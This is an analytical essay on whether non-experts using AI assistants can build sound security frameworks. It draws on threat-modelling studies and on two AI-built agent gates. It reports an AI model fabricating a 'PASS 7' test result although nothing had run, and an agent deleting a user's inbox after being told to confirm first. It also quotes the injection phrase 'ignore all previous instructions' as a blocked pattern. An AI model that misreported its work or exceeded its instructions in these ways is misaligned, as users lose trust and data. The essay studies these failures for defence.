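# Can one person with AI assistants design a credible security framework in an afternoon?

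## What a security framework is and what makes one credible

A security framework is an organised set of threats, requirements and safeguards for protecting a system. Some exist only as documents, while others are running software. Trained people have usually produced them by studying a system, working out how an attacker could abuse it and choosing safeguards to prevent that. AI assistants, meaning general-purpose AI models that people use through a chat window or as agents that write and run code, will now draft an entire framework for anyone who asks, including people with no training or work experience in security.

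The quality of such a framework affects practical decisions. If a non-specialist can design a decent defence in an afternoon, a small clinic has less reason to pay a consultant, large firms may need fewer security designers, and anyone estimating the damage from future cyberattacks should assume that defences are built faster than they used to be. But if the framework only looks good, the clinic and the firms may cut their security spending and rely on a framework that doesn't protect them.

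Some firms already rely on AI for part of this work. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, an automated reviewer reads a project's design document, compares it with a catalogue of known attack techniques and suggests countermeasures. Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the reviewer saved most of the application security team's time. Project teams may now approve their own launches when Claude rates the risk as low enough. But Anthropic sells Claude, and it employs security staff who can notice the reviewer's mistakes, so this is weak evidence about a beginner working alone. There appears to be no controlled study in which untrained people, each working alone, spend about four hours on a design and experts judge the results without knowing which had AI help.

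### Four things people call a framework

Part of the difficulty is the word itself, which covers at least four products that take very different amounts of work.

A security framework can be a policy or a list of safeguards. One example is the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 from the US standards agency NIST (2024), which sorts the outcomes an organisation should aim for and leaves open how to reach them. An afternoon is probably plenty for a framework of this kind, because an AI assistant can draft a presentable policy in minutes and the person can spend the remaining hours reading it and removing whatever does not apply. But nobody can test a policy by running it, as they can with software, so its mistakes may stay hidden for a long time.

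A threat model is more demanding. It is a structured account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it and what its owners will do about it. *Threat modeling*, by Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, gives figures for a typical professional project that add up to about 45 expert hours, including 11 for review. A four-hour afternoon is less than a tenth of that. In *Threat modeling in 3 hours* (2026), the consultancy Nexcur says that a workshop that used to take three days now takes three hours with Claude. That is a firm's claim about its own service, and a human still has to overrule Claude at four points. A non-specialist could plausibly produce a first draft for one modest system in an afternoon, but would have trouble knowing when to overrule the AI.

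An architecture is the arrangement of a system's parts and the checks between them. It specifies, for example, which component holds the passwords, which ones may read the database, and where requests are first checked. One person with an AI assistant could produce a diagram and a few pages of reasoning in four hours. But the assistant cannot tell whether the diagram matches the system people actually use if it is working from an incomplete description.

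An afternoon is enough time to build a surprising amount of working software, since by Clinton's account Anthropic's teams can make several prototypes of a major feature in hours. Ong and Vikati (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build the same web application, with log-in, file uploads and administrator controls. Their prompts listed the features but left the security choices open. They then ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. Both agents scored 92 to 96% when they built on FastAPI, a toolkit for web software, but only 73 to 75% on another toolkit, Next.js. About half of that gap came from automatic protections written by FastAPI's developers rather than by the agents.

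People who like a prototype can also miss its faults. *The VibeSec Reckoning* describes a video-making tool that a marketing employee at the consultancy Thoughtworks built by vibe coding, which means telling an AI what the software should do and accepting the code without inspecting it. The technical team that took over the tool to extend it to 10,000 employees had to stop work twice, both times because the AI had suggested an approach with serious security implications.

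### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Of the four products, the threat model has the most developed method, and researchers have measured it most closely. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, describes threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to identify security and privacy concerns. The practitioners insist that everyone can and should do it. The work follows four plain questions, which a simple example, a log-in page, can illustrate.

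The first question is "What are we working on?" Many people ask what they are *building* instead. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, objects to that wording because it brings in finished parts of the system that are hard to change. For the log-in page, the usual answer is a data flow diagram. A visitor types a name and password, the browser sends them to a program on a server, and the program compares them with a stored record. The diagram shows the visitor, the program and the store, with arrows for the data moving between them. It also marks where data passes from a stranger's machine to the owner's.

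Beginners stall at the question "What can go wrong?", and STRIDE exists to help them answer it. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) proposed it for Microsoft's product teams as six categories of threat. Shostack later taught Microsoft's developers with a chart that pairs each category with the security property it violates.

| Category | Property under attack | Example on a log-in page |
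|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fake copy of the page collects visitors' passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder alters the stored password records |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The server keeps no log of failed attempts, so an intruder can deny having tried |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An error message reveals which e-mail addresses have accounts |
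| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of attempts ties up the server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A missing check lets an ordinary user join the administrators |

The analyst takes each element of the diagram in turn. People outside the system, such as the visitor, pose a risk of spoofing and repudiation. Data flows and data stores are vulnerable to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and a running program is vulnerable to all six kinds of threat. STRIDE is still the default method. In a practitioner survey reported by the Shostack + Friends Blog, 88% of respondents said it was part of their company's approach.

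The next question is "What are we going to do about it?" The owner of the page can reduce a threat, for instance by limiting how often a visitor may guess. They can also remove the threat by dropping the feature, pass the risk to someone else, or accept it and write down why.

The Manifesto's last question, whether the team did a good enough job, is the hardest of the four to answer. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen watched ten teams of computer science students in their last master's year apply STRIDE to a digital publishing system, before AI assistants existed. The teams spent 25.1 hours on average and found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. At the faster rate, an afternoon produces about seven. Roughly four in five of the threats they listed were correct, but they missed about 64%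 of those they should have found. They also rated the method as fairly easy and did not seem to notice how much they had missed.

Experience helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues gave two teams of automotive practitioners, seven people in all, six hours to analyse an app that updates a vehicle's control units. One team found about 3 correct threats an hour and the other about 2.6.

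Counting what a team missed requires a complete list to compare against, but the experts who write those lists also disagree and forget things. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using software that its makers had deliberately filled with flaws. They measured coverage, the share of known flaws that a threat model anticipates. Given only a data flow diagram, their own tool, which runs on GPT-5, anticipated 46 of the 63 flaws in a practice banking application. With more documentation and two runs merged, it anticipated 58, a coverage of 92%. Microsoft's conventional tool anticipated 35.

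All of those figures beat the students' average, although the best student team overlooked only two threats. The two studies used different systems and different measures, so the size of the gap between their results isn't meaningful. Coverage also doesn't penalize a tool for padding its list with every threat imaginable. And the researchers supplied correct diagrams, which a non-specialist might get wrong.

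### The reference monitor

Threat modelling produces a list of threats, and one of the oldest standards for the architecture that addresses them is still among the most useful. It comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on what was then a new problem. People with different security clearances wanted to share one computer, and any of them might be hostile. Keeping outsiders away from the machine was no longer enough, because the attacker could be a legitimate user.

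Anderson's panel recommended controlling every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs. The reference monitor is the checkpoint that does this. It holds, in effect, a table with users and programs down the side and files and devices along the top, and each cell states what that user may do with that object. A program that asks to read a file gets through only if the cell allows it. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

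- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it on every access, without exception.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson applied them to GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day. Its hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But the system suspended that check whenever the operating system's supervisor program did work on the user's behalf, so the check did not cover every access. If the supervisor itself is counted as the reference monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Testers had also already broken into the system, so it failed the requirement to resist tampering.

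The same reasoning applies to small modern systems. A website's log-in page is not a reference monitor if a visitor can skip it by typing the address of an inner page. In *I'm a garlic farmer with no PC*, garlicfarmer describes an AI-built security gate with the same weakness; its maker admits that it works only when the program it guards calls it. The size requirement matters especially when AI writes the code, because code now takes very little effort to produce, but somebody has to verify every extra line in the checkpoint.

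### Credible and sound

A framework is credible if a competent reader finds it convincing on inspection. It is sound if, once built as designed, it withstands an attacker who knows the design. People easily confuse the two, and most of the argument about AI-assisted design depends on how far credibility is evidence of soundness.

*On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues) suggests that a useful description of a threat points to the design flaw and a remedy, argues why the threat matters, and fits the system at hand. In the paper's example, a traditional tool prints "User can be spoofed", while a tool built on a language model describes an attacker who holds up a good photograph of the user to fool the facial recognition. The second description is plainly more helpful. Such detail also used to show that an expert had thought about the system,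 but an AI assistant now supplies it with almost no effort, so readers should probably give it less weight than they once did.

In *Schneier's Law*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier traces his earlier warnings that any designer, from a beginner to a leading expert, "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break". The mistake is to treat that failure as evidence that the algorithm is strong. Schneier later extended the point to security systems in general and concluded that a designer's record of breaking other people's systems is part of the evidence for a system's security. A non-specialist with an AI assistant has no such record. Their failure to find a hole is very weak evidence that a design is secure, because they would not have found the hole in a bad design either.

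Expert review helps less than people tend to think. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier (1999) describes a client with no cryptographic training who wanted his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, broke the repaired version in two days, and then broke the next repair as well. The fourth version survived the 40 hours that the contract paid for, which satisfied the client. Schneier thought him worse off in one respect, since he now had a written analysis to show buyers and a cipher whose flaws, if any, were no longer obvious. Anderson's panel had similarly said that when a "tiger team", as hired attackers were called in the 1970s, fails to break into a system, the system's security remains unknown.

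Home-made designs of this sort are used in real systems. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) quotes researchers who attacked the OMA digest, a home-made component of a protocol for smart electricity grids. They recovered its secret key with 13 queries, and a refined attack needed four.

A beginner's framework may still be sound. Schneier advises using what others have already tested for years, and a web application made of standard parts needs far less invention than a cipher. The FastAPI result also supports this. A framework designed in an afternoon is most likely to be sound when it contains almost nothing new, and an assistant that steers its user towards well-tested components may do more good than one that helps them invent.

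### What the price of a defence includes

Drafting means writing down the threats, the requirements and the design. Checking means finding out whether the draft is right, through expert review, testing or attack. Building means turning the design into working safeguards, and running means keeping those safeguards working as the system, its users and its attackers change.

People differ on what to include in the cost of security work. Shostack leaves repairs out of the cost of threat modelling, just as software firms do not count bug fixes as a cost of testing. That is fair when judging threat modelling as an activity, but whoever pays for the defence also pays for the repairs. The total cost also depends on when the security work is done. Anderson's panel saw little chance of securing a system afterwards if its designers had not planned for security from the start, so an owner who drafts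 the framework after building the system may have to pay to rebuild it.

The "afternoon" claim applies to drafting and, for small systems, to some of the building. Saving time there can create more checking work. Clinton reports that once most of Anthropic's developers were running several coding agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as humans could review the code. Running the framework has no end date. The Manifesto's practitioners value continuous refinement over a single delivery, because a threat model describes the system as it was when someone drew the diagram.

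## A security gate built by a farmer with AI assistants

PipeOS is an AI-built security gate that works only when the program it guards calls it. Its maker, who posts online as garlicfarmer, grows garlic in South Korea, owns no computer and cannot program. The farmer built it in early 2026 through AI chat windows on a phone. The evidence for this is the farmer's own published account, which mentions no public copy of the code.

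The farmer wanted to guard OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines and instruct by text message. It can run commands, handle files and act on its user's e-mail. Two serious vulnerabilities had just come to light, and one let an attacker take over the agent through a crafted link. OpenClaw could also do damage without an attacker. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told it to confirm before acting and then watched it mass-delete her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

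### Who did what

The farmer kept several chat windows open and copied text between them. Claude wrote the engine, 920 lines of Python that decide whether a command may run. MiniMax, a Chinese model, wrote the wrapper, 800 lines of TypeScript that attach to OpenClaw and pass commands to the engine. ChatGPT tightened the wording of the security claims in the post, and Gemini reviewed the post's tone. The farmer said what to build, asked why things worked as they did, and objected when a part looked wrong.

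The farmer came up with the idea of a checkpoint outside OpenClaw. Claude added features the farmer hadn't known to ask for, such as a "circuit breaker" that blocks everything after too many failures in a row. When the farmer asked why the engine ran as a separate process, Claude answered that a thief can tell a guard in the same room to look the other way. The farmer found this sensible and kept the arrangement. So a person with no security training ended up with a decision that most professionals would defend and a plain explanation for it.

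The gate took longer than an afternoon. The farmer says they had AIs build things "for the past few days", but doesn't say how many hours that took. They also provided Claude with similar code from earlier experiments to start from. In a later post, *I'm a Garlic Farmer. I Build Software on My Phone*, they give the same figures, 920 lines and 116 tests, for the security layer of a different tool, so the two projects probably share an engine. They also report having had about 10,000 conversations with AI systems over two years. Those conversations weren't security training, but they gave the farmer far more practice with AI assistants than most beginners have.

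*How a Korean Garlic Farmer and 3 LLMs Rebuilt an Error Handling System* (2026), a log of one later session, gives a better idea of what this farmer gets done in four hours. The farmer and three models added about 80 lines to three files of another project. Gemini needed roughly two minutes for the first of the four changes, so the AI's writing speed was clearly not what limited the work, and most of the evening probably went on planning, copying and confirming. The main check was that the files were still valid Python, which is no evidence that they work correctly. Altering existing code takes longer per line than generating new code, so 80 lines is not a fair estimate of how much of PipeOS an afternoon would have produced.

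### One command through the gate

Suppose OpenClaw is about to run a command that deletes every file on the machine. The wrapper is attached to a hook, a point where OpenClaw lets outside code intervene. It holds the command back and sends it in a web request to the engine, which runs separately with its own memory.

The engine first compares the command with lists of what it allows and blocks. For example, it allows listing a folder or opening a notes file but blocks deleting everything. It also looks for signs of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. It blocks any request containing the phrase "ignore all previous instructions". Another check covers protected files, including the system's password file and the files that hold the agent's own standing instructions. A counter tracks recent failures and trips the circuit breaker if there are too many.

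The engine then returns "OK" or "BLOCKED" and writes the decision to a log. If the engine is down, the wrapper blocks the command. Engineers call this failing closed, and it is the right default for a gate.

### Measured against the reference monitor

Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor suit PipeOS well, because the farmer set out to build that kind of checkpoint.

The basic design is good because the engine decides and the wrapper enforces, and security architects recommend keeping those two jobs apart. The farmer and Claude were aiming at much the same thing as OpenShell, a professional product that NVIDIA announced in March 2026 and that can guard the same agent. NVIDIA described enforcing policy outside the agent's process as OpenShell's core architectural decision, and it also wants customers to separate agent behaviour, policy definition and policy enforcement. OpenShell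 is an early preview and these are the seller's own descriptions, so they show what professionals aim for, not whether they have achieved it.

PipeOS does not meet the requirement that every access go through the checkpoint. OpenClaw consults PipeOS, but nothing in the operating system forces it to. The farmer calls this the biggest weakness and says that a compromised agent would not call the gate. OpenShell instead runs the whole agent inside a sandbox whose limits apply whether or not the agent cooperates.

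The gate is only partly tamper-resistant. The engine runs in a separate process, which protects its memory from the agent. But the messages between the wrapper and the engine aren't authenticated, so neither program can verify who sent the messages it receives. The farmer knew this too, and listed signed responses as a next step.

PipeOS should do best on size, since a competent programmer could probably read its 920 lines of Python in a day. But no such programmer appears to have done so, and the farmer, who can't read code, has to rely on an AI's explanation of what each line does. Even a perfect checkpoint would also be limited by the rules it applies, and the farmer expects a skilled attacker to find a way around lists of patterns.

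By its maker's own account, PipeOS is not sound. The post describes it as a personal experiment that nobody should deploy, and asks readers what is missing and how to make the check mandatory. The page shows no replies. Admitting such limits usually makes readers trust an author's judgement more, but some of the frankness here may come from ChatGPT, which tightened the wording of the claims.

### What 171 passed tests are worth

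The 171 passed tests advertised in the post's title are weaker evidence than they sound to a non-specialist. A software test runs a piece of code and compares the result with an expected one, and for PipeOS the AIs chose the expected results. Claude delivered the engine and its 116 tests together. If Claude wrongly took a dangerous command to be harmless, the engine would let it through and any test of that command would pass.

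Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. They collected faulty programs written by five AI models, then had the same models write tests for them. When a model saw only the task description, its tests caught 25% of the faults. When it wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, they caught about 14%. The researchers chose faults that are hard to catch, so both figures would be higher for ordinary mistakes. Once a model had seen the code, adding the task description made almost no difference, which suggests that it relied on the code to determine what the program should do.

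Writing more tests didn't help either. When prompted to question its own first attempt, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the task description alone, but caught fewer faults. A reader can therefore learn very little from the count of 171 tests.

Some AI-written tests fail when a mistake in the code is corrected. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three established software libraries and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the altered code. Depending on the library, between 8% and 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse and exposed the fault. Most of the others gave no useful signal. In one case, the planted fault made an ordinary call to the library crash, and the AI wrote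 a test that passed only if the call crashed.

If someone later repaired the gate, a test like that would start failing, and to a person who cannot read code, the repair would look like the error. The researchers followed such tests through the libraries' later changes, and 83% to 91% still required the faulty behavior at the end.

Both studies used fairly small models and ordinary programming faults, not security holes. The farmer's engine came from Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model that may well write better tests. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the model's size, because a danger the AI overlooks will be missing from both the code and the tests. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, reaches a similar conclusion and calls for independent validation.

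It is also hard to know what the PipeOS tests check. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 recorded runs in which six models tried to repair real software. The models' test files had substantially more lines that print a value than lines that check one. The farmer would not notice this imbalance, which a programmer would see at a glance.

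The remaining 55 tests concern the wrapper. MiniMax's sandbox could not reach Claude's engine at first, so MiniMax wrote a fake engine and ran 43 tests against it. Those tests show that the wrapper works with MiniMax's guess at how the engine would behave. After drafting the post, the farmer realised that the real engine and the wrapper had never exchanged a message. The farmer then pasted the engine's code into MiniMax's window and had it run the two programs together, and all 12 scenarios passed.

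Those 12 are the best evidence in the post. The two models' only contact was through the farmer's copying, yet their programs worked together, and the gate blocked commands when the engine was down. But nothing ran on a real OpenClaw, so no test could show whether OpenClaw submits every command to the gate. The farmer thinks the design is weakest on that point.

The reports themselves may also be unreliable. In *A mere farmer built a personal AI agent*, posted under the name c ck, the farmer describes catching MiniMax in a fabrication during later work, when it reported "PASS 7" although the log showed it had run nothing. There is no sign that this happened with PipeOS. But the farmer had no computer to repeat MiniMax's 55 reported tests on, and tells readers to treat all the results as self-reported.

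After the incident, the farmer built a check that compares what an AI claims with what actually ran. Another check, meant to catch invented numbers, was too strict. It blocked a valid instruction to change line 921 of a file because the number 921 hadn't appeared in any earlier output, and after that it blocked every request for analysis. An untrained person can notice when a safeguard blocks normal use, but it takes training to notice what it wrongly lets through, and the farmer had only the AIs to rely on for that.

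### An engineer with the same idea

Zachary Brooks, a senior network security engineer at NVIDIA with a master's degree in cybersecurity, built something similar at about the same time and describes it in *AI Agents Built My Security Framework*. His SafeAgentFramework also stands between an AI agent and its tools. It refuses everything that a written policy doesn't allow, and it gives the same vague error whether a tool is forbidden or doesn't exist, so the agent can't learn the rules by trial and error.

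Brooks wrote little of the code himself, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each change and went back and forth with the AI author until it had no important objections. Brooks then reviewed the change and decided whether to accept it. The first version took roughly a day and about $60 in fees. It had about 1,900 lines and 176 tests, close to the size of PipeOS.

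He then gave the finished code to a separate AI agent for grading. The agent rated the security four out of five and especially praised the central checkpoint, describing it as impossible to bypass. But the same review listed a function that ran tools without checking the policy, so the framework fails the same requirement as PipeOS. The 176 tests hadn't caught this flaw, and apparently neither had the AI reviewer or Brooks. The grader also found that the framework gave all the machine's stored keys and passwords to every program it started.

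Brooks had AI agents work through 21 repairs, most of them with GLM-5, a cheaper open model. The code grew to more than 3,500 lines and the tests to 278. The second grading gave security five out of five and again identified new faults. A repair had introduced one of them, and another could leave the framework running with only part of its policy loaded.

The grades deserve less weight than the reported faults. Claude Opus 4.6 did both the reviewing and the grading, so it was grading work it had already helped to approve, and a score out of five doesn't measure whether the framework would withstand an attack. But an engineer can check whether a reported fault exists by opening the file.

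That ability is the main thing Brooks had that the farmer lacked. Brooks could confirm that the function skipped the policy, understand why this mattered more than an outdated instruction page, and reject a bad repair. His project also ran conventional tools, including a scanner for insecure code, whose results don't depend on a language model. The farmer could only ask another AI, and knew the risk, having written that two AIs may agree on the same wrong answer.

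Brooks had other advantages, such as a spare computer on a separate network, so the two cases don't isolate the effect of training. The AI grader caught the bypass before he did, which suggests that a non-specialist should at least have a fresh AI review the code. The evidence for his framework is also limited, since he reports no outside attack on it and had not yet used it with his own agents.

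His training shows most clearly in his doubts about the whole project. He isn't sure the framework is useful, because a restricted user account, narrower permissions for each key and a standard sandbox could achieve similar results. The farmer had heard of operating-system controls like these and asked readers about them, but didn't know where to start.

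## Three views of what such cases show

A garlic farmer and a security engineer each got a working gate out of AI assistants within days, but neither first version forced every access through its checkpoint. One could draw any of three conclusions from this: that designing defences has become easy, that AI produces convincing designs with faults a beginner can't see, or that drafting has become easy but the effort has moved to checking, building and running the design. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some writers who argue for one concede a good deal to another.

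### Designing defences has become cheap

The optimistic view has three premises:

- Most of what a defender needs to know is already in print, in standards, textbooks and accounts of past attacks.
- AI models have absorbed that material and can apply it to a particular system on request.
- Most organisations lack even the basics, so an ordinary, competent framework would be a large improvement on what they have.

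If all three are true, a shortage of expertise no longer limits ordinary defences, and one person with an AI assistant can produce in an afternoon work that a small organisation could never have afforded before.

The first premise is well supported. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models could break into networks by themselves. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, points out that professionals had been giving the advice in that warning for years, if not decades. An AI assistant is likely to get such old, public advice right. It is less likely to get a complete worked design right. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* attributes the odd threat models that chatbots produce to a shortage of training data, which presumably exists because companies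 seldom publish their threat models.

The premise that firms lack the basics is half right, at least for Britain. According to the government's official *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), only 30% of businesses had carried out a risk assessment that covered cyber security. A quarter had a formal incident response plan, and 24% reported having controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate. In another government report, *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, 49% of businesses said they were short of basic technical security skills. Yet 81% had up-to-date malware protection, 74% had firewalls and 73% restricted administrator rights. So firms mostly have the tools but lack the planning. This fits the optimistic view fairly well, because an AI assistant can draft risk assessments and response plans.

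But something other than the price of drafting may be holding these firms back. Among small businesses, the share that had done a risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%, even though anyone could have asked a chatbot for either document. The falls only returned both shares to their level of two years earlier, and just 31% of all businesses were using AI or considering it, so this is weak evidence about firms that tried doing so. DSIT also found that the typical business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and an owner with that experience may not want a framework even if it is free.

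The value of an AI-assisted security framework to an organisation that wants one depends largely on what it would have had otherwise. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, Shostack doubts that chatbots will produce decent threat models soon, but acknowledges that using a chatbot might make products more secure than doing no threat modelling or leaving it to untrained people.

Frank Wang, a practitioner, comes close to the optimistic view. In Frankly Speaking's *The changing buy vs. build calculus for security*, Wang argues that companies used to buy security products because their engineers had no time to build them. Wang estimates, without giving measurements, that AI now multiplies an engineer's output five to ten times, so security teams can build their own. But the article addresses people who already run security teams, and Wang still wants humans to review the most critical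 parts. Wang also expects AI to widen the gap at first between teams that know how to direct it and teams that don't, and a non-specialist would start in the second group.

### Redwood Research's forecast

*Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* (Shlegeris, 2024) makes a bolder claim about AI-assisted defence, and predates most of today's tools. It argues that many good security practices go unused because they need too much human labour, or because the people carrying them out would themselves need watching. Abundant AI labour could make these practices practical, and the paper describes four ways this might happen. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, was responding to many people's worry that spies would steal the most advanced AI models and that AI companies could not stop them. Shlegeris replied that by then the companies would have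 powerful AI to guard the models with.

One of the four is now a commercial product. Staff rarely have time to investigate every alert that security software raises about suspicious activity, so Shlegeris suggested that AI should do it. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that Google's agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and takes 60 seconds to do what typically took an analyst 30 minutes. These are the seller's figures, and they don't include how often the agent reached the right verdict.

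Another proposal, fine-grained permissions, partly works. It lets each person and program do only what their job requires. Shlegeris's example is SELinux, a tool for setting precise permissions on Linux, which hardly anyone outside the military uses because it is so annoying to configure. Amazon's cloud service poses a similar problem, with more than 20,000 separate permissions. In *IAM Policy Autopilot*, Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write permission lists for ten small programs, each in four programming languages, and ran the programs. After a plain request, the program ran successfully only 25% of the time. Success rose to 90% when the researchers told Claude to fill in every blank and to use a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything, wherever it was unsure.

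Each list cost about five cents. On average the lists granted about 1.45 times as many permissions as the program strictly needed, compared with 51 times for the best possible selection of Amazon's ready-made lists. That is a real saving in expert labour. But the count doesn't measure how much each permission covers, and wildcards make it cover more, so the instruction that got the programs running also weakened the defence. As with the farmer's own checks, a non-specialist would notice a list that is too strict but probably not one that is too permissive. Filieri and colleagues also wrote a program that does the job without AI, and it succeeded with nine of the ten.

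The other two proposals concern employees. In one, an AI reads every command that staff type, blocks the very suspicious ones and flags the doubtful ones for review. In the other, which Shlegeris calls trust displacement, staff can't run dangerous commands themselves and instead ask an AI administrator in plain English, which makes it harder to slip in a subtly harmful instruction. There appears to be no public account of a company doing either across its workforce. Shlegeris noted that the same methods would work on untrusted AI models. The farmer's gate is a crude version of the first proposal here, using fixed lists where Shlegeris imagined an AI's judgement.

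Redwood Research's argument supports the optimistic view less than its title suggests. It concerns insiders at an AI company and assumes that the guarding AI is not itself working against the company. Shlegeris was also "very unsure" whether the methods would radically reduce security risk overall. Part of the argument applies poorly to outsiders, because a stranger attacking a clinic's website can usually try again, whereas an employee who tries to trick the AI guard may lose their job after the first attempt, even if the hundredth would have succeeded. The argument is also about the labour of operating safeguards rather than drafting designs, so it is mainly useful as a reply to people who say that this labour will stay expensive.

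### AI supplies the look of expertise

The second view is that what a design leaves out can matter more than the quality of what it includes, because an attacker looks for something the designer didn't think of. An AI assistant can make almost any design credible, but a beginner has no good way to tell whether the design is sound.

Among named writers, Shostack comes closest to holding this view. In Shostack + Friends, he examines a threat model that an AI assistant wrote for a small web application, which a technology magazine published as an example of what a good prompt can do. He calls it a bad threat model and "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Its list of "assets at risk" mixes things worth stealing with methods of attack and the damage they cause. For example, it lists the integrity of the application "through unsafe object deserialization", which is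 a way of breaking in. His main complaint is that such a list is hard to act on and gives the reader little idea of what a better analysis would have found.

This criticism is fair but doesn't show that the answer was useless. It warned of passwords stored as plain text, database queries that an attacker could rewrite, and three other serious mistakes. An owner who fixed all five would probably have a safer application. Shostack also objects that the assistant didn't start from the four questions, a method that Shostack developed and teaches for a living. The example doesn't settle whether the assistant missed anything serious, which is the most important question on this view.

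A beginner may not even read the answer closely. In *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, Shostack observes that language models sound confident, which persuades people, and that their output is tedious, so people don't read it carefully. Shostack also discusses a more theoretical worry, from a paper on "Potemkin understanding". When a person passes a well-made test, we infer that they understand the subject, because the test catches the ways people typically misunderstand it. If a model misunderstands in ways that no human would, a good score is much weaker evidence that it understands. Shostack thinks this applies to threat modelling, but offers no test of it, and admits that intuition alone would not have predicted everything language models can already do.

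This view needs the distinction between skill and ability that Schneier draws in an essay first published in The Guardian. For most of history, Schneier writes, the two were the same thing. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and whatever they could really do, they could do because they understood computers. Later, "script kiddies" ran attack tools that other people had written, and understood very little. They had ability without skill, and AI is now giving many more people much more of that kind of ability.

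The essay is about attackers, though, and Schneier never says that defences drafted with AI are hollow. Still, there is a good reason to extend the distinction between ability and skill to defence. An unskilled attacker can tell whether an attack worked by whether it got them in, but an unskilled defender who sees no trouble for a month can't tell whether the safeguards held, nobody attacked, or an intruder got in unnoticed. Ability without skill is therefore probably less useful to a defender, unless something else supplies the missing feedback.

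Schneier also expects AI to help defenders. Schneier writes that "the benefit to our collective security will be enormous" from models that review code, find vulnerabilities and fix them automatically, and that any solution to AI-driven attacks will involve using AI to defend. This is consistent with the second view, since an AI that finds and repairs flaws supplies some of the feedback a beginner lacks. But it means Schneier can't be cited for the claim that AI gives defenders only an appearance of security.

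### The cost has moved

The third view is that drafting has become cheap but was never most of the cost of a security framework. Experienced people must also check the design, build it and keep it running, and cheap drafts give them more to do. The total cost therefore falls much less than the cost of drafting, and for some organisations it could rise.

Ross Haleliuk, a company founder who writes about the security industry, disagrees with Wang, a friend, in Venture in Security's *There’s only one kind of tool security teams should be building*, arguing that AI has cut the cost of building a tool but not the cost of owning it. Someone has to update the tool whenever a system it connects to changes, repair it at inconvenient hours and teach new staff how it works. Over the years, this usually costs far more than the first version did. If a home-made safeguard fails, there is no supplier to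 share the responsibility. Auditors may not accept it as proof of protection, and in some cases an insurer might refuse to pay. That last risk could affect many businesses in Britain, where DSIT found that 47% had some form of cyber insurance.

Haleliuk also disputes the optimists' first premise. Security firms see attacks on many customers at once and build what they learn into their products. Much of that knowledge is never published, so a model can't have learned it. Haleliuk guesses that AI will raise the share of companies able to build their own security products from 1–2% to 4–7%, but admits the numbers are made up.

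The argument is strongest for large products, such as those that monitor thousands of machines for intruders. A clinic's response plan needs some upkeep, but far less. Haleliuk encourages security teams to build small tools for reports and routine workflows. A security vendor sponsored the newsletter issue that carried the article.

The security consultancy SRLabs argues in *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* that AI has made both software and reports of its flaws easy to produce, while the number of experts who must verify them has not grown. After Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to find more than 500 flaws in open-source software, Joe Malcolm noted on a security mailing list that two of the three published examples did not yet appear in releases. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying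 rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because checking the bad ones took too much work.

SRLabs sells audits and says demand for them is rising, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Its examples also concern flaws in code, which are easier to check than flaws in designs. It recommends acting on a reported flaw only with evidence such as a failing test or a minimal demonstration. That is sensible, but nobody can ask for a demonstration of a threat that was left out of the design.

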